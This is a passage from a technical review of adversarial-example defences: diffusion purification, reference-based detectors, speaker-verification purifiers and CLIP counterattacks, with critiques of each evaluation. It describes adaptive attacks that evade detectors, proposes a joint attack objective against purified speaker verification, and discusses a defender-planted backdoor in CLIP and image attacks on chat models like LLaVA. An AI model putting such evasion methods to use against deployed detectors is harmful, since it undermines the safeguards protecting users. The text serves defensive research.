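Another way to limit the displacement is to pull the image back towards the observed input during denoising. An earlier method, GDMP, does this at every step. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 75.59% under BPDA, but Lee and Kim reduced it to 24.06% with an attack that used gradients of the purification process. On ImageNet, Sun and colleagues measured only 0.39%. The observed input contains the attack, so a purifier that stays too close to it restores the attack too.

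*NADD* tries to keep the surrogate neither too close nor too far away. It first adds nearly 50 times as much noise, relative to the image, as DiffPure does at t = 100. This hides almost all of the content, which the defence then has to recover from the observed input. It picks a target

x̃ + r · u

where u is a random direction of length 1 and r is a random distance between an inner and an outer radius. Each denoising step combines the model's own update with a move towards this target. The weight on the target shrinks as the noise decreases, and below a set noise level it is zero.

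The correction must stop early. When it continued to the end, the model reconstructed the perturbation, and robust accuracy was close to zero. The surrogate therefore needs some freedom to move away from the observed input, but this freedom also displaces it on clean images, so stopping too early lowers clean accuracy.

The paper's theorem gives only weak support for the ring. It bounds the distance from the observed input, not from the clean sample, and only until the correction stops. The guaranteed probability of staying outside the inner radius is 1/(2√(2π) · N), where N is the number of steps, or about 0.5% for N = 38.

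The experimental results are stronger. With a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10, NADD reached 90.22% clean accuracy and 59.52% accuracy under PGD with EOT. A method by Lee and Kim that purifies each image eight times reached 55.82% under the same attack. NADD is also faster, taking about 1.1 seconds per ImageNet image compared with 47 seconds for Lee and Kim's method.

NADD's record of 44.23% on ImageNet comes from AutoAttack, which Lee and Kim found to be the weaker test for such defences. On CIFAR-10, NADD's accuracy was 71.09% under AutoAttack, nearly 12 points higher than under PGD with EOT, so the ImageNet figure may also be too high. The attacks averaged over NADD's random numbers instead of fixing them. Since NADD adds so much noise, a test with fixed random numbers would help show whether its accuracy comes from better purification or from being harder to attack.

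### Blur, occlusion and distortion

All the methods so far assume the attacker adds a small number to each colour value. An attacker could instead blur the image, cover part of it with a patch or bend it slightly. Such changes can be large in pixel distance, so the clean sample may lie far outside any small ball around the observed input.

Nan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *NAPPure*, estimate the clean image and the change together. Let T(x̂, v) be the image that results from applying a change with parameters v to x̂. For blur, v is the set of weights with which each pixel mixes with its neighbours. For distortion, it is a map of how far each pixel has moved. The method starts with x̂ equal to the observed input and v set to "no change", then alternately adjusts both to minimise

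E‖D(x̂ + s · n) − x̂‖² + λ₁ · φ(v) + λ₂ · ‖x̃ − T(x̂, v)‖²

Here D is a diffusion model's denoiser and s is the strength of the added noise n. The first term is small if x̂ looks like a natural image, because the denoiser then recovers it from its noisy version. The second penalises extreme changes. The third requires the estimated clean image and the estimated change to reproduce the observed input.

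On GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic signs, NAPPure averaged 70.8% accuracy under the three kinds of attack, compared with 43.2% for standard purification and 33.8% for adversarial training.

The third term is a useful check on a surrogate reference, and the defender can compute it without the clean sample. But it works only if the defender knows which kind of change to expect. It also cannot distinguish a blurred photograph of a sharp sign from a sharp photograph of a faded one if the two look the same, so the defender must then rely on the other two terms. For ordinary additive attacks, the check rules out no surrogate on its own, because v can always be the difference between the observed input and that surrogate.

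### Whether purifiers reverse the perturbation

In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied what purifiers do to perturbations at each pixel. They randomly raised or lowered every colour value in an image by 16/255, purified the result and compared it with the purified original. They used five random patterns and averaged ten purification runs each time. A location counts as purified if its output never moves by more than 2/255. It counts as smooth if its output always moves by more than that and in the same direction, even though the input moved both ways. All others count as sensitive.

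Few locations were purified in this sense, and many were smooth. Wang and colleagues conclude that purifiers rarely reverse a perturbation and more often suppress or redirect it. This fits with Liu and Wei's results, but the evidence is less direct because it comes from random noise and includes no measure of distance to a clean image.

Chance could also account for some of the smooth locations. All five differences use the same baseline, which is an average of random runs. If a purifier ignored the added noise and its output varied only at random, the baseline would be the highest or lowest of the six averages a third of the time, and all five differences would then have the same sign. The 2/255 threshold excludes some of these cases but probably not all.

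The same paper gives a practical reason not to rely on keeping the purifier secret. Wang and colleagues computed attacks through a simple DDIM purifier with three denoising steps, then tried them on other purifiers in front of the same ResNet-50 classifier. The attacker knew the classifier but had no access to these other purifiers or their random numbers. With perturbations of up to 4/255 on ImageNet-type images, the attacks succeeded 63.6% of the time against DiffPure and 91.2% against SSNI. SSNI may have done worse because it adds less noise to images that look clean according to their scores.

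## Detecting attacks by comparing an input with its reference

Diffusion purifiers change clean images as well as attacked ones, so their output is a poor copy of the clean sample. A defender can still use that output as a reference to detect attacks, provided that attacked inputs differ from their references more than clean inputs do.

### Thresholds and false alarms

The defender makes a reference x̂ from the observed input x̃ and computes a score

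S(x̃) = D( z(x̃), z(x̂) )

where D is a distance such as L1 or L2. If the score is above a threshold T, the system flags the input as attacked. MagNet rejects inputs in a similar way, as do some detectors for speech.

To choose T, the defender scores a set of clean images and decides what share of them can be wrongly flagged as attacks. With 10,000 clean images and a false-alarm rate of 5%, T is the value that 500 of the scores exceed. Setting T requires no attacked images, but the false-alarm rate holds only while later inputs resemble these clean images.

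A lower threshold catches more attacks but raises more false alarms. Researchers often summarise this trade-off with the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a random attacked input scores higher than a random clean one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

A detector with a high AUC can still miss many attacks when its false-alarm rate is kept low. If the scores of clean and attacked inputs follow normal distributions of equal width, a detector with an AUC of 0.98 catches about 90% of attacks at a 5% false-alarm rate, while one with an AUC of 0.89 catches only about 54%.

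False alarms matter most when attacks are rare. Suppose 10 of 10,000 inputs contain an attack and the detector catches 9 of them. At a 5% false-alarm rate, it also flags about 500 clean inputs, so fewer than 2% of its alarms are real.

### Why the reference need not match the clean sample

A latent mask ranks the features within one image, so small errors in individual features can change it. A detector can tolerate much larger errors because it ranks whole images by their scores. For example, if clean inputs score between 3 and 4 and attacked inputs between 5 and 7, a threshold of 4.5 separates them perfectly. But a clean input's score is its reference error, so even the references for clean inputs are at least 3 away from the right features.

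On a clean input, the reference error is the shift b in the three-part split of the signal. A large shift is tolerable if its size hardly varies between images, because the defender can set T just above it. If the size varies widely, T has to be higher and weaker attacks go unnoticed.

Detection doesn't supply a label, so the system has to refuse a flagged input or pass it to a person.

### Feature squeezing

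Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, made references with simple image filters, which they called squeezers. One reduces the number of colour levels. Others smooth the image, for instance with a median filter. The detector runs the network on the input and on each squeezed version, then compares the class probabilities p:

S(x̃) = max over squeezers q of ‖ p(x̃) − p(q(x̃)) ‖₁

The score lies between 0 and 2. Because it is the largest value from any squeezer, an attack is missed only if every squeezer gives a low value, but one high value is enough to flag a clean image by mistake.

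With its threshold set for a false alarm rate of about 5%, the detector caught about 98% of successful attacks on MNIST and about 85% on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. These attacks were not designed to evade the squeezers.

Handwritten digits suit the method because nearly every pixel is close to black or white. Rounding to two levels removes any moderate perturbation and barely changes the clean image. But photographs use the whole range of intensities. With 5 bits per colour, the levels are about 8.2 steps apart, so an attack that moves a value by 8 steps shifts it to the next level about 97% of the time, and rounding leaves the attack almost intact.

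*Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) describes an adaptive attack that looks for perturbations that fool the network both before and after squeezing. The attack used small perturbations to defeat colour reduction and smoothing, separately and together.

### BEYOND: altered copies as references

*Be Your Own Neighborhood* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2024) uses altered copies of the input as references. Its detector, BEYOND, makes 50 copies by cropping the input, flipping it, recolouring it and converting it to greyscale. The copies still contain the attack, but He and colleagues expect that an attacker who can easily move one image's features will struggle to move the features of all its copies.

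A separate self-supervised network, trained to give altered versions of the same image similar features, processes the input and the copies. One part of the network predicts a label, and another produces a list of numbers r that represents the image. BEYOND then makes two checks:

- It counts the copies whose predicted label matches the protected classifier's label for the input, and flags the input if there are too few.
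- It computes the cosine similarity between r(x̃) and r for each copy, and flags the input if too many copies fall below a set similarity. (The published pseudocode has this condition the wrong way round, apparently by mistake.)

The table gives the share of attacks detected when the attacker did not know about BEYOND. The perturbation limit was 8/255.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, 5% false alarms | CIFAR-10, 3% | ImageNet, 5% | ImageNet, 3% |
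|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 86.16% | 76.37% | 61.05% | 51.74% |
| PGD | 82.80% | 69.50% | 89.80% | 82.20% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 91.48% | 85.29% | 76.69% | 68.50% |
| AutoAttack | 93.42% | 88.33% | 84.25% | 72.06% |

For PGD on CIFAR-10, BEYOND had an AUC of 0.965 but missed about 17% of attacks at a 5% false-alarm rate. The bell-curve conversion predicts a detection rate of 82%, close to the measured 82.8%.

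The label check partly tests whether an attack on the classifier also fools a second, self-supervised network. But the two networks must also disagree on at least 12.56% of clean ImageNet images, because the classifier labels 80.86% of them correctly and the self-supervised network 68.30%. The label threshold has to allow for these mismatches, which may help explain why BEYOND catches fewer FGSM and Carlini–Wagner attacks on ImageNet.

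A useful copy weakens the attack but hardly changes the features of a clean image. In one comparison, recolouring, resizing and rotation gave an average AUC of 0.971, while greyscale, flips and cropping gave 0.926. Mixup, which blends two images, gave about 0.90, probably because it changes clean images too much.

### Adaptive attacks on BEYOND

An attacker who knows about BEYOND has to change the classifier's label, make the copies agree with the new label and keep their features similar to the input's. According to He and colleagues, the last two goals conflict because making the copies agree on a wrong label requires a large perturbation, while keeping the features similar requires a small one, so the gradients partly cancel. Even so, an attack that combined all three goals reduced BEYOND's AUC on CIFAR-10 to 0.639.

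They also used an attack designed to evade detectors, from *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (Bryniarski and colleagues, 2021). Its orthogonal version follows the part of the classifier's or the detector's gradient that does not interfere with the other. Its selection version follows one of the two gradients at each step. In the results below, the defence counts as successful on an attacked image if the classifier labels it correctly or the detector flags it, at a false-alarm rate of 5%.

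| Classifier on CIFAR-10 | Perturbation limit | Orthogonal | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.01 (about 2.6/255) | 88.38% | 79.63% |
| Undefended | 8/255 | 13.80% | 8.04% |
| Adversarially trained | 0.01 | 96.30% | 95.80% |
| Adversarially trained | 8/255 | 94.50% | 91.50% |

Conflicting gradients make a suitable perturbation harder to find, but one may still exist. At 8/255, the selection attack found one for about 92% of images against an undefended classifier.

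The results for adversarially trained classifiers, 94.5% and 91.5%, are probably too high. In another test, He and colleagues ran AutoAttack against four such classifiers and then added BEYOND. The combined system handled between 81.3% and 84.4% of attacked images correctly. An attack that also targets the detector should do at least as much damage, so the two higher figures can't be the worst case unless the tests differed in some other way.

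For the best of the four, the classifier alone was correct on 66.2% of attacked images, and adding BEYOND raised this to 84.4%. BEYOND therefore caught about 54% of the classifier's errors, far below its 93.42% detection rate for AutoAttack on an undefended network. Attacks on robust networks may be harder to detect.

He and colleagues report that the combined system's clean accuracy rises from 92.23% to 92.83%, but they count a misclassified clean image as correct if BEYOND flags it. If BEYOND flags 5% of clean images, users would receive the right label for only about 90% of all clean images.

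### Score norm and velocity norm

Some generative models provide a detection score without a separate reference image. Yoon, Hwang and Lee (2021), in *Adversarial Purification with Score-based Generative Models*, use the length of the score, the gradient that points towards more probable images. Their model learns the score by removing Gaussian noise of strength σ, so that

x ≈ x̃ + σ² · s(x̃)

The right-hand side is a reference made in one denoising step. Its distance from the observed input in pixel space is σ²‖s(x̃)‖, so a threshold on the score's norm is also a threshold on this distance.

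Attacked CIFAR-10 images usually had longer scores than clean ones, both under PGD and under BPDA. The exceptions were joint attacks, which divide each step between fooling the classifier and following the score:

x̃ ← x̃ + α · [ ½ sign(s(x̃)) + ½ sign(∇L) ]

Following the score makes the image more natural by the model's measure. Doing so weakened the attack only slightly. Without the detector, the purifier's accuracy was 70.61% under a joint attack and 70.01% under BPDA, both averaged over the purifier's randomness.

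Yoon and colleagues use the detector to avoid purifying clean images unnecessarily. Clean accuracy rises from 86.14% to 95.74%, almost that of the undefended network, and accuracy under BPDA stays near 70%. But BPDA does not constrain the norm of the score. An attack that fooled the classifier while keeping this norm small might pass as a clean image and avoid the stronger purification. The 70% figure is also doubtful because Croce and colleagues later reduced the purifier's accuracy to 33.7%.

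*FlowPure* derives a similar score from its learned path. It trains a network to output a velocity v close to x − x̃, where x̃ is an attacked image and x is its clean original. At the start of the path, v therefore estimates the change needed to restore the input, and x̃ + v is a one-step reference. The detection score is ‖v‖².

When the network was trained on PGD images, this score detected PGD almost perfectly on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, outperforming BEYOND. FlowPure detected larger perturbations more easily, whereas BEYOND's performance levelled off or fell slightly as perturbations grew. BEYOND was generally better on Carlini–Wagner attacks, which use smaller perturbations. An image with a small perturbation needs only a small repair, so its velocity is hard to distinguish from that of a clean image.

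The comparison favours FlowPure because its network had trained on the same type of attack, while BEYOND uses only clean images. FlowPure's developers also had to write their own version of BEYOND from the published pseudocode. None of the attacks was designed to evade either detector. When the same PGD-trained network was used as a purifier, accuracy fell from 92.23% under ordinary PGD to 1.17% under DiffHammer, an adaptive attack. An attacker with that much control over the network's output could probably keep the velocity small as well.

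### A deepfake study and the effect of JPEG compression

Clean inputs in practice can differ from the images used to set the threshold. Kim, Kim and Woo (2026) encountered this problem in *Adversarial Deepfake Generation and an Investigation of Purification-Based Adversarial Detection*, when they looked for ways to detect attacks they had made in a competition. They had generated 1,002 fake faces and attacked them with PGD at 2/255, which made deepfake detectors classify the faces as real.

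They first cropped each image in three ways and recorded how the outputs of eight deepfake recognisers changed. A classifier trained on these 24 changes separated attacked images from clean ones with an AUC of 0.981. But saving a real photograph as a JPEG at quality 70 caused nearly the same pattern of changes as an attack (cosine similarity 0.964, compared with 0.674 for a strong blur). On the competition's images, false alarms rose steeply as JPEG quality fell.

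| Estimated JPEG quality | Images | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Below 50 | 556 | 87.2% |
| 50–59 | 618 | 71.7% |
| 60–69 | 469 | 43.1% |
| 70–79 | 823 | 23.0% |
| 80–89 | 1,091 | 10.5% |
| 90 or above | 2,445 | 6.7% |

The organisers did not say how they had processed the images, so Kim and colleagues estimated the quality from the block patterns that JPEG leaves behind.

Kim and colleagues' next detector measured how far an image's features lay from the average features of real and fake images, relative to the usual spread. In a pilot with 100 images per category, it had an AUC of 1.000. On the full test set, it caught none of the 1,002 attacked images. They had recalculated the averages and spreads from the larger collection, which raised the mean distance from 224 to 1,514 and made the old decision boundary useless.

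A version of feature squeezing worked best. It applies a 3 × 3 median filter M and measures

| f(M(x̃)) − f(x̃) |

where f is the recogniser's raw output before conversion to a probability. Using raw outputs matters because probabilities stay close to 0 or 1 over a wide range. For one recogniser, filtering changed the raw output by an average of 31.06 on attacked images and 0.85 on real ones. Converting to probabilities and back reduced the 31.06 to 0.30.

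Kim and colleagues compared six recognisers built on the same CLIP image network but adapted to deepfakes in different ways. EFFORT, which adapts the network by decomposing its weight matrices, performed best.

| Attacked images | AUC, uncompressed | AUC, JPEG quality 80 |
|---|---|---|
| The team's competition entries | 0.98 | 0.79 |
| AI-generated images from several sources | 0.81 | 0.58 |
| Face swaps | 0.89 | 0.68 |
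| Faces with altered expressions | 0.89 | 0.72 |

The other five recognisers had AUCs between 0.41 and 0.91 on uncompressed images. Combining four filters raised EFFORT's result for compressed competition entries from 0.79 to 0.88, but no combination worked at JPEG quality 70 or below. For face swaps at quality 70, the single filter had an AUC of 0.47, slightly worse than guessing.

Even without compression, an AUC of 0.89 corresponds to catching only about half of attacks at a 5% false-alarm rate. The 0.98 may be unusually high because EFFORT was one of the twelve networks that the competition entries targeted. None of the attacks tried to keep the filter's effect small, so the study does not show how well the signal would work against an attacker who knew about it.

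### Attacks on the distance between an image and its reconstruction

Some detectors of AI-generated images use a related computation. Many image generators contain an autoencoder, which compresses an image with an encoder E and restores it with a decoder G. The autoencoder tends to reproduce images from its own generator more accurately than real photographs. A detector called AEROBLADE therefore computes

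d( x, G(E(x)) )

and classifies the image as generated if the distance is small. Here d compares the two images through the features of another network.

In *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples*, Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer (2026) used 20 steps of PGD to increase this distance. They tested AEROBLADE and two similar detectors on 300 generated images and 100 photographs. Perturbations of 3/255 or 4/255 generally reduced the AUC to 0.5 or below. Attacks computed with one autoencoder also worked against others, and they still worked after JPEG compression or blurring.

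These attacks only increase the distance, but someone trying to evade an attack detector has to keep it small. Jiang, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Fragile Reconstruction*, provide evidence that this is possible too. They attacked AEROBLADE and two other detectors on four datasets, each with 5,000 real and 5,000 generated images. At 8/255, the accuracy of every detector fell to nearly zero. Accuracy that low requires errors on real images as well as generated ones, so for AEROBLADE the attack must have reduced the distance for real images and increased it for generated ones.

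When the attacker knew neither the detection method nor the generator used in its training, average accuracy was between 49% and 52%, about the same as guessing. Jiang and colleagues found that adversarial training and diffusion purification helped little. They attribute this to the reconstruction error being so weak that a small perturbation can overwhelm it.

The attackers in both studies only had to control the distance. An attacker facing a protected classifier also has to change the predicted label, which uses up some of the permitted perturbation. The adaptive attacks on BEYOND suggest that a perturbation of 8/255 is often enough to do both when the classifier itself is undefended.

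### What a strong detector implies about classification

Tramèr (2022) proves in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that a detector robust to attacks of size ε could be turned into a classifier robust to attacks of size ε/2. Robust detection here means that the system accepts a clean image x and labels it correctly, and that for every image within ε of x, it either gives the correct label or raises an alarm.

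If an attacked image x̃ is within ε/2 of x, the new classifier searches all images within ε/2 of x̃ for one that the detector accepts, then returns that image's label. The search always succeeds because x is among the candidates. Any accepted image it finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from x, so its label must be correct.

The accepted image acts as a surrogate reference. It gives the right label even if it is not the clean sample. But finding it may be impossible in practice, because a CIFAR-10 image has up to 9³⁰⁷² candidates at ε = 8/255 and the proof gives no efficient way to search them.

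Tramèr therefore uses the result to check claims about detectors. The new classifier's robust accuracy at ε/2 is at least

clean accuracy − false-alarm rate − share of images with an undetected successful attack at ε

If a CIFAR-10 classifier had 95% clean accuracy, its detector had 5% false alarms, and attackers could evade the system on only 1% of images at 16/255, then an inefficient classifier with at least 89% robust accuracy at 8/255 would exist. The best fixed network reaches 74.97%. The proof ignores computing time, so it doesn't rule out such a detector, but the result is more likely to come from a weak attack. Tramèr examined 13 published detectors and found that the claims for 11 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any known at the time.

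BEYOND's 94.5% with an adversarially trained classifier passes this check. If the classifier's clean accuracy is about 92%, the implied robust accuracy at 4/255 is at least 92 − 5 − 5.5, or about 82%, which is plausible for a network trained to resist perturbations twice as large. The evidence against the 94.5% is that AutoAttack did more damage without targeting the detector.

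## References for speech and for image-and-text models

Researchers have also compared inputs with references for recorded speech and for models that combine images with text. For speech, the defender compares a similarity score before and after processing the recording. For image-and-text models, some defences correct the features directly instead of building a reference image.

### Speaker verification and equal error rate

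A speaker verification system decides whether a caller's voice belongs to the person they claim to be. A network turns the new recording into an embedding, a list of numbers that describes the voice. The system compares this with the embedding of an enrolment recording that the real person made earlier, and accepts the caller if the similarity score is above a threshold.

At a higher threshold, the system accepts fewer impostors but rejects more genuine speakers. The equal error rate (EER) is the error rate at the threshold where these two rates are equal. With an EER of 1%, the system accepts 1% of impostors and rejects 1% of genuine speakers at that threshold.

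In *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification*, Bai, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured an EER of 1.25% on unattacked recordings for ECAPA-TDNN, a widely used verification network. A 50-step gradient attack raised the EER to 69.35%, although the perturbation averaged less than a thousandth of the speech's energy. An EER above 50% means that impostors tend to score higher than genuine speakers.

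### Comparing scores before and after processing

A detector from 2022 makes its reference with a neural vocoder, a network that generates a sound wave from a spectrogram (a record of how much energy the sound has at each frequency over time). The defender re-synthesises the observed recording x̃ to get the surrogate x̂, then computes

| s(x̃, e) − s(x̂, e) |

where e is the enrolment recording and s is the similarity score. A vocoder trained on natural speech should reproduce a genuine recording well enough to leave its score almost unchanged, but lose some of the detail that an attack depends on.

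However, the vocoder must not be too accurate. Verification networks usually start by computing a spectrogram, so a vocoder that perfectly reproduced the spectrogram it was given would pass most of the attack on to the verifier. Autoencoders that copy their input have the same problem.

Bai and colleagues applied the same test with purifiers in place of the vocoder. One purifier, AudioPure, adapts DiffPure to sound. They ran it with and without its denoising stage to separate the effects of noise and denoising. With a single step of noise, the EER on attacked recordings was 3.85% with denoising and 4.05% without it. For images, by contrast, Liu and Wei found that most of the compression came from denoising. The verifier may simply tolerate light noise well, since noise alone raised the EER on genuine recordings only from 1.25% to 2.80%.

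Bai and colleagues therefore dropped the denoiser and trained a network to predict useful noise for each recording. For a purifier P and a clean recording x, training minimises

max(0, m − s(x, P(x))) + max(0, m − s(x, P(x̃)))

plus a penalty on the strength of the noise. The margin m is close to 1. The first term keeps purification from changing the voice on clean recordings, and the second pulls the attacked recording's embedding back towards the clean one. This trains the reference error directly, much as Liao and colleagues' feature-matching denoiser does for images.

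The purified sound is a poor copy. Relative to the speech, the distortion in the output of the best variant, PnP-Diff, has about 145 times as much energy as the attack did. With the threshold set for 1% false alarms on clean recordings, PnP-Diff still detected 96.6% of PGD attacks. An earlier detector, which hides a tenth of the spectrogram and fills it in with a diffusion model, caught 94.1% even though the EER on its reconstructions was 18%.

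Plain random noise also caught 94.55%, so the learned noise adds only about two percentage points.

### Attacks tuned to one purifier

Those detection rates come from attacks on the verifier alone. Bai and colleagues also attacked each purifier and the verifier together, then removed the purifier and rescored the same recordings. In the table, the detection rates are for PGD and the EERs are for an iterative version of FGSM with momentum.

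| Purifier | Attacks detected | EER, attack on verifier alone | EER, adaptive attack | Same adaptive recordings, purifier removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AudioPure | 94.75% | 3.85% | 10.40% | 8.60% |
| Random noise | 94.55% | 3.80% | 41.60% | 2.40% |
| PnP-Gaussian | 93.40% | 6.70% | 53.30% | 1.20% |
| PnP-Diff | 96.60% | 4.45% | 11.15% | 14.60% |
| PnP-Diff, two steps | 95.60% | 4.10% | 9.35% | 2.70% |

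PnP-Gaussian, which adds its predicted noise to the recording at full strength, failed completely as a purifier. But on the recordings that made it fail, the verifier by itself had an EER of 1.20%, about the same as on unattacked speech.

This disagreement could still reveal the attack. Suppose an impostor's recording scores 0.1 before purification and 0.7 afterwards, while a genuine recording goes from 0.75 to 0.70. A system that used only the purified score would accept the impostor, but the change of 0.6 would expose the attack. In an ordinary attack, the score instead falls from high to low after purification, so the absolute difference detects both kinds of attack.

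Bai and colleagues report no detection rates for these adaptive recordings, and their attack had no reason to keep the two scores together. A proper test would aim at both paths at once, for example by maximising

min( s(x̃, e), s(P(x̃), e) ) − λ · | s(x̃, e) − s(P(x̃), e) |

The first part raises whichever score is lower, and the second keeps the difference small. Such an attack may well succeed. The adaptive recordings for PnP-Diff raised the EER to 11.15% with the purifier and 14.60% without it, even though the attack targeted only the purified path. These averages don't show whether the same recordings fooled both paths.

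### Counterattacks that start from the suspect image

CLIP's users can write new class descriptions at any time, so a defence should not depend on a fixed list of classes. Adversarial training of CLIP generalises poorly. In *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025) tried three versions of it on a collection of small photographs, and CLIP's average clean accuracy on 16 other datasets fell from 61.51% to between 40.25% and 51.02%.

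Their alternative, test-time counterattacks, leaves CLIP unchanged and searches for

δ = argmax ‖f(x̃ + δ) − f(x̃)‖₂, with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 4/255

where f is CLIP's image encoder. The search pushes the image away from its own observed embedding, so the fixed reference point is the suspect input itself. Nothing in the formula points towards the clean sample. The hope is that any large move will take the image out of the region where the attack put it.

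A search like this would damage clean images, so Xing and colleagues first check whether it is needed. They add random noise n of up to 4/255 and measure how far the embedding moves:

‖f(x̃ + n) − f(x̃)‖ / ‖f(x̃)‖

If the result is at least 0.2, the defence keeps the noisy image and stops; otherwise, it begins the counterattack. Images attacked with PGD usually move less than clean ones under light noise, a property that Xing and colleagues call "false stability".

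Feature squeezing assumes the reverse, that attacked inputs change more than clean ones. Wu and colleagues' noise tests suggested that this holds better for attacks that make the smallest change needed to fool the model than for PGD. A detector that compares an input with a slightly noisy copy could therefore miss strong attacks because their consistency signal is too low.

The counterattacked image is also unsuitable as a reference for measuring feature changes, because the search maximises its distance from the observed input. The measured change would be large even for a clean image.

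With an attack limit of 1/255, two counterattack steps raised average accuracy on attacked images from 2.70% to 39.17% and lowered clean accuracy from 61.51% to 59.75%. Random noise alone gave 3.86% accuracy on attacked images. With a limit of 4/255 and five steps, accuracy under attack was 20.63%. At 1/255, raising the threshold from 0.2 to 0.4 increased accuracy under attack to 44.52% but reduced clean accuracy to 47.75%, because the defence counterattacked many more clean images.

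In these tests, the attacker knows CLIP's weights but not the defence. Xing and colleagues outline an adaptive attack that computes gradients through one counterattack step, but give no results for it.

### ATAC and the direction of the attack

Su and Balogh (2025), in *ATAC*, point out that a counterattack may escape in a direction that has nothing to do with the correct class. Their method estimates a direction from altered copies of the image instead. It makes five copies, one by flipping the image and four by rotating it by 15 or 30 degrees either way, and computes how far each copy's embedding lies from the original:

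dᵢ = f(x̃ᵢ) − f(x̃)

(The published formula subtracts in the opposite order, apparently by mistake, since that would move the embedding away from the copies.) The average of these differences, d̄, points towards the mean embedding of the copies, which serves as a surrogate reference in feature space and has no corresponding image.

The method then measures how well the five differences agree, using their average cosine similarity with d̄. For a clean image, they tend to point in scattered directions. For an attacked image, each copy weakens the same perturbation, so they tend to line up. If the average similarity is above 0.85, the embedding becomes

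f(x̃) + 7 · d̄

and CLIP classifies the result. This goes to the mean of the copies and then six times as far again. Steps of three or more give nearly the same accuracy, probably because CLIP compares only directions. As the step grows, the answer depends less on where the features are and more on which way they moved.

Under PGD at 4/255, ATAC averaged 80.94% accuracy on 13 datasets, compared with 0.11% for undefended CLIP. ATAC's average under attack was also well above CLIP's 62.57% on clean images. On Country211, where the task is to identify which of 211 countries a photograph was taken in, ATAC classified 65.55% of attacked images correctly, compared with 15.25% of clean images for CLIP.

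ATAC can't have achieved this by recovering the clean sample, because CLIP misclassifies most clean samples in Country211. The extra information comes from the true label, which leaks through the attack, as it did in the defences that Malik and colleagues tested.

Su and Balogh reached a similar explanation and tested it by varying how much the attack used the true label. The table gives averages over six datasets, on which undefended CLIP has 60.81% clean accuracy.

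| Attack | Undefended CLIP | ATAC |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, 4/255 | 0.03% | 81.36% |
| PGD, 127.5/255 | 0.00% | 88.74% |
| PGD, stopped at the first wrong label | 0.03% | 54.13% |
| Moves the features as far as possible, without a label | 10.04% | 37.51% |
| Targeted PGD | 0.21% | 35.44% |

The second row shows how misleading a fixed attack can be. With a limit of 127.5/255, an attacker could turn every image into the same uniform grey, and no defence could then do better than guess. ATAC's 88.74% therefore reflects the particular perturbations PGD produces and is very little evidence of robustness. The last two rows, where the attack doesn't maximise the loss on the true label, are a fairer measure of how well the copies restore the features.

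Su and Balogh also designed two adaptive attacks. One avoids the correction by keeping the five differences scattered. The other lines them up so that the correction moves the embedding into a wrong class. On a different set of six datasets, ATAC's accuracy fell from 76.67% to 24.25% under the first attack and 7.21% under the second. They also attacked the counterattack defence in two ways, which lowered its accuracy from 16.46% to 2.78% and 1.28%.

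### Backdoor as Probe

In *Backdoor as Probe*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) build the comparison between clean and attacked features into CLIP in advance. They do this with a backdoor, a hidden link in a network between a trigger and a response. Attackers normally plant backdoors, but here the defender plants one that is triggered by the typical effect of an attack.

The defender takes 1,000 ImageNet photographs, attacks them with PGD, and averages the change in the activations h at one layer of the image encoder. This is an average consistency signal with known clean samples, but it keeps the direction of each change. The defender then keeps the part of the average that lies in directions clean images hardly use, which gives a trigger direction t. A second direction y, also little used by clean images, carries the response. The edit to the layer's weight matrix W is

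W′ = W + y · tᵀ / ‖t‖²

With the published settings, an activation of size 1 in the trigger direction adds 8 to the output in the response direction. If the total response is above a threshold, the system treats the input as attacked. Wang and colleagues set the threshold so that 5% of clean ImageNet images exceed it.

Detection may not require the backdoor. The activations h come before the edited matrix, so a defender could measure their size in the trigger direction in an unmodified network and apply a threshold.

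For images it flags, the method first takes two counterattack steps like those of Xing and colleagues, then one step that moves the activations closer to the range seen in clean images. Most of the benefit comes from the counterattack. With only the step towards clean activations, which is closer to building a surrogate reference, average accuracy under attack on 16 datasets was 22.3%, compared with 52.3% for the full method.

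These are the ImageNet results for two sizes of CLIP under ten-step PGD at 1/255. R-TPT is a slower method that adjusts the text prompt for each image and combines predictions from many altered views.

| Defence | Large CLIP, clean | Large CLIP, attacked | Smaller CLIP, clean | Smaller CLIP, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.1% | 0.6% | 63.9% | 0.0% |
| Counterattacks | 54.7% | 35.8% | 40.9% | 27.8% |
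| R-TPT | 71.2% | 60.0% | 66.7% | 51.0% |
| Backdoor as Probe | 65.9% | 60.7% | 60.3% | 39.6% |

Backdoor as Probe clearly beats the counterattacks, but it ties with R-TPT on the larger network and does worse on the smaller one. It is faster than R-TPT, averaging about 31 milliseconds per image compared with 176. The figures for counterattacks may be too low. On a third CLIP network, Wang and colleagues measured 24.6% accuracy under attack on ImageNet for the counterattack method, while Xing and colleagues had reported 38.41% for the same network and attack limit.

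None of the attacks in the table was adaptive. In a separate test on the smaller network, Wang and colleagues raised the classification loss while keeping the backdoor's response low, which reduced accuracy from 39.6% to 27.2%. But this attack evaluates the loss before the repair, a flaw it shares with the early tests of self-supervised repair. An attack that evaluated the loss on the repaired image would probably reduce accuracy further, since the repair relies mainly on a counterattack, and Su and Balogh's adaptive attacks reduced the accuracy of the counterattack defence to almost zero.

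### Chat models that read images

Chat models that accept images often process them with CLIP or a similar network. An attacker can aim for a false description or a harmful answer instead of a wrong class. Backdoor as Probe helps little in this setting. Wang and colleagues tested it on 100 photographs that the model LLaVA had to caption, using two attacks with perturbations of up to 16/255. On a scale where the undefended model's captions for clean images score 100, the defence raised scores only from 21.1 to 24.6 under one attack and from 19.1 to 23.6 under the other.

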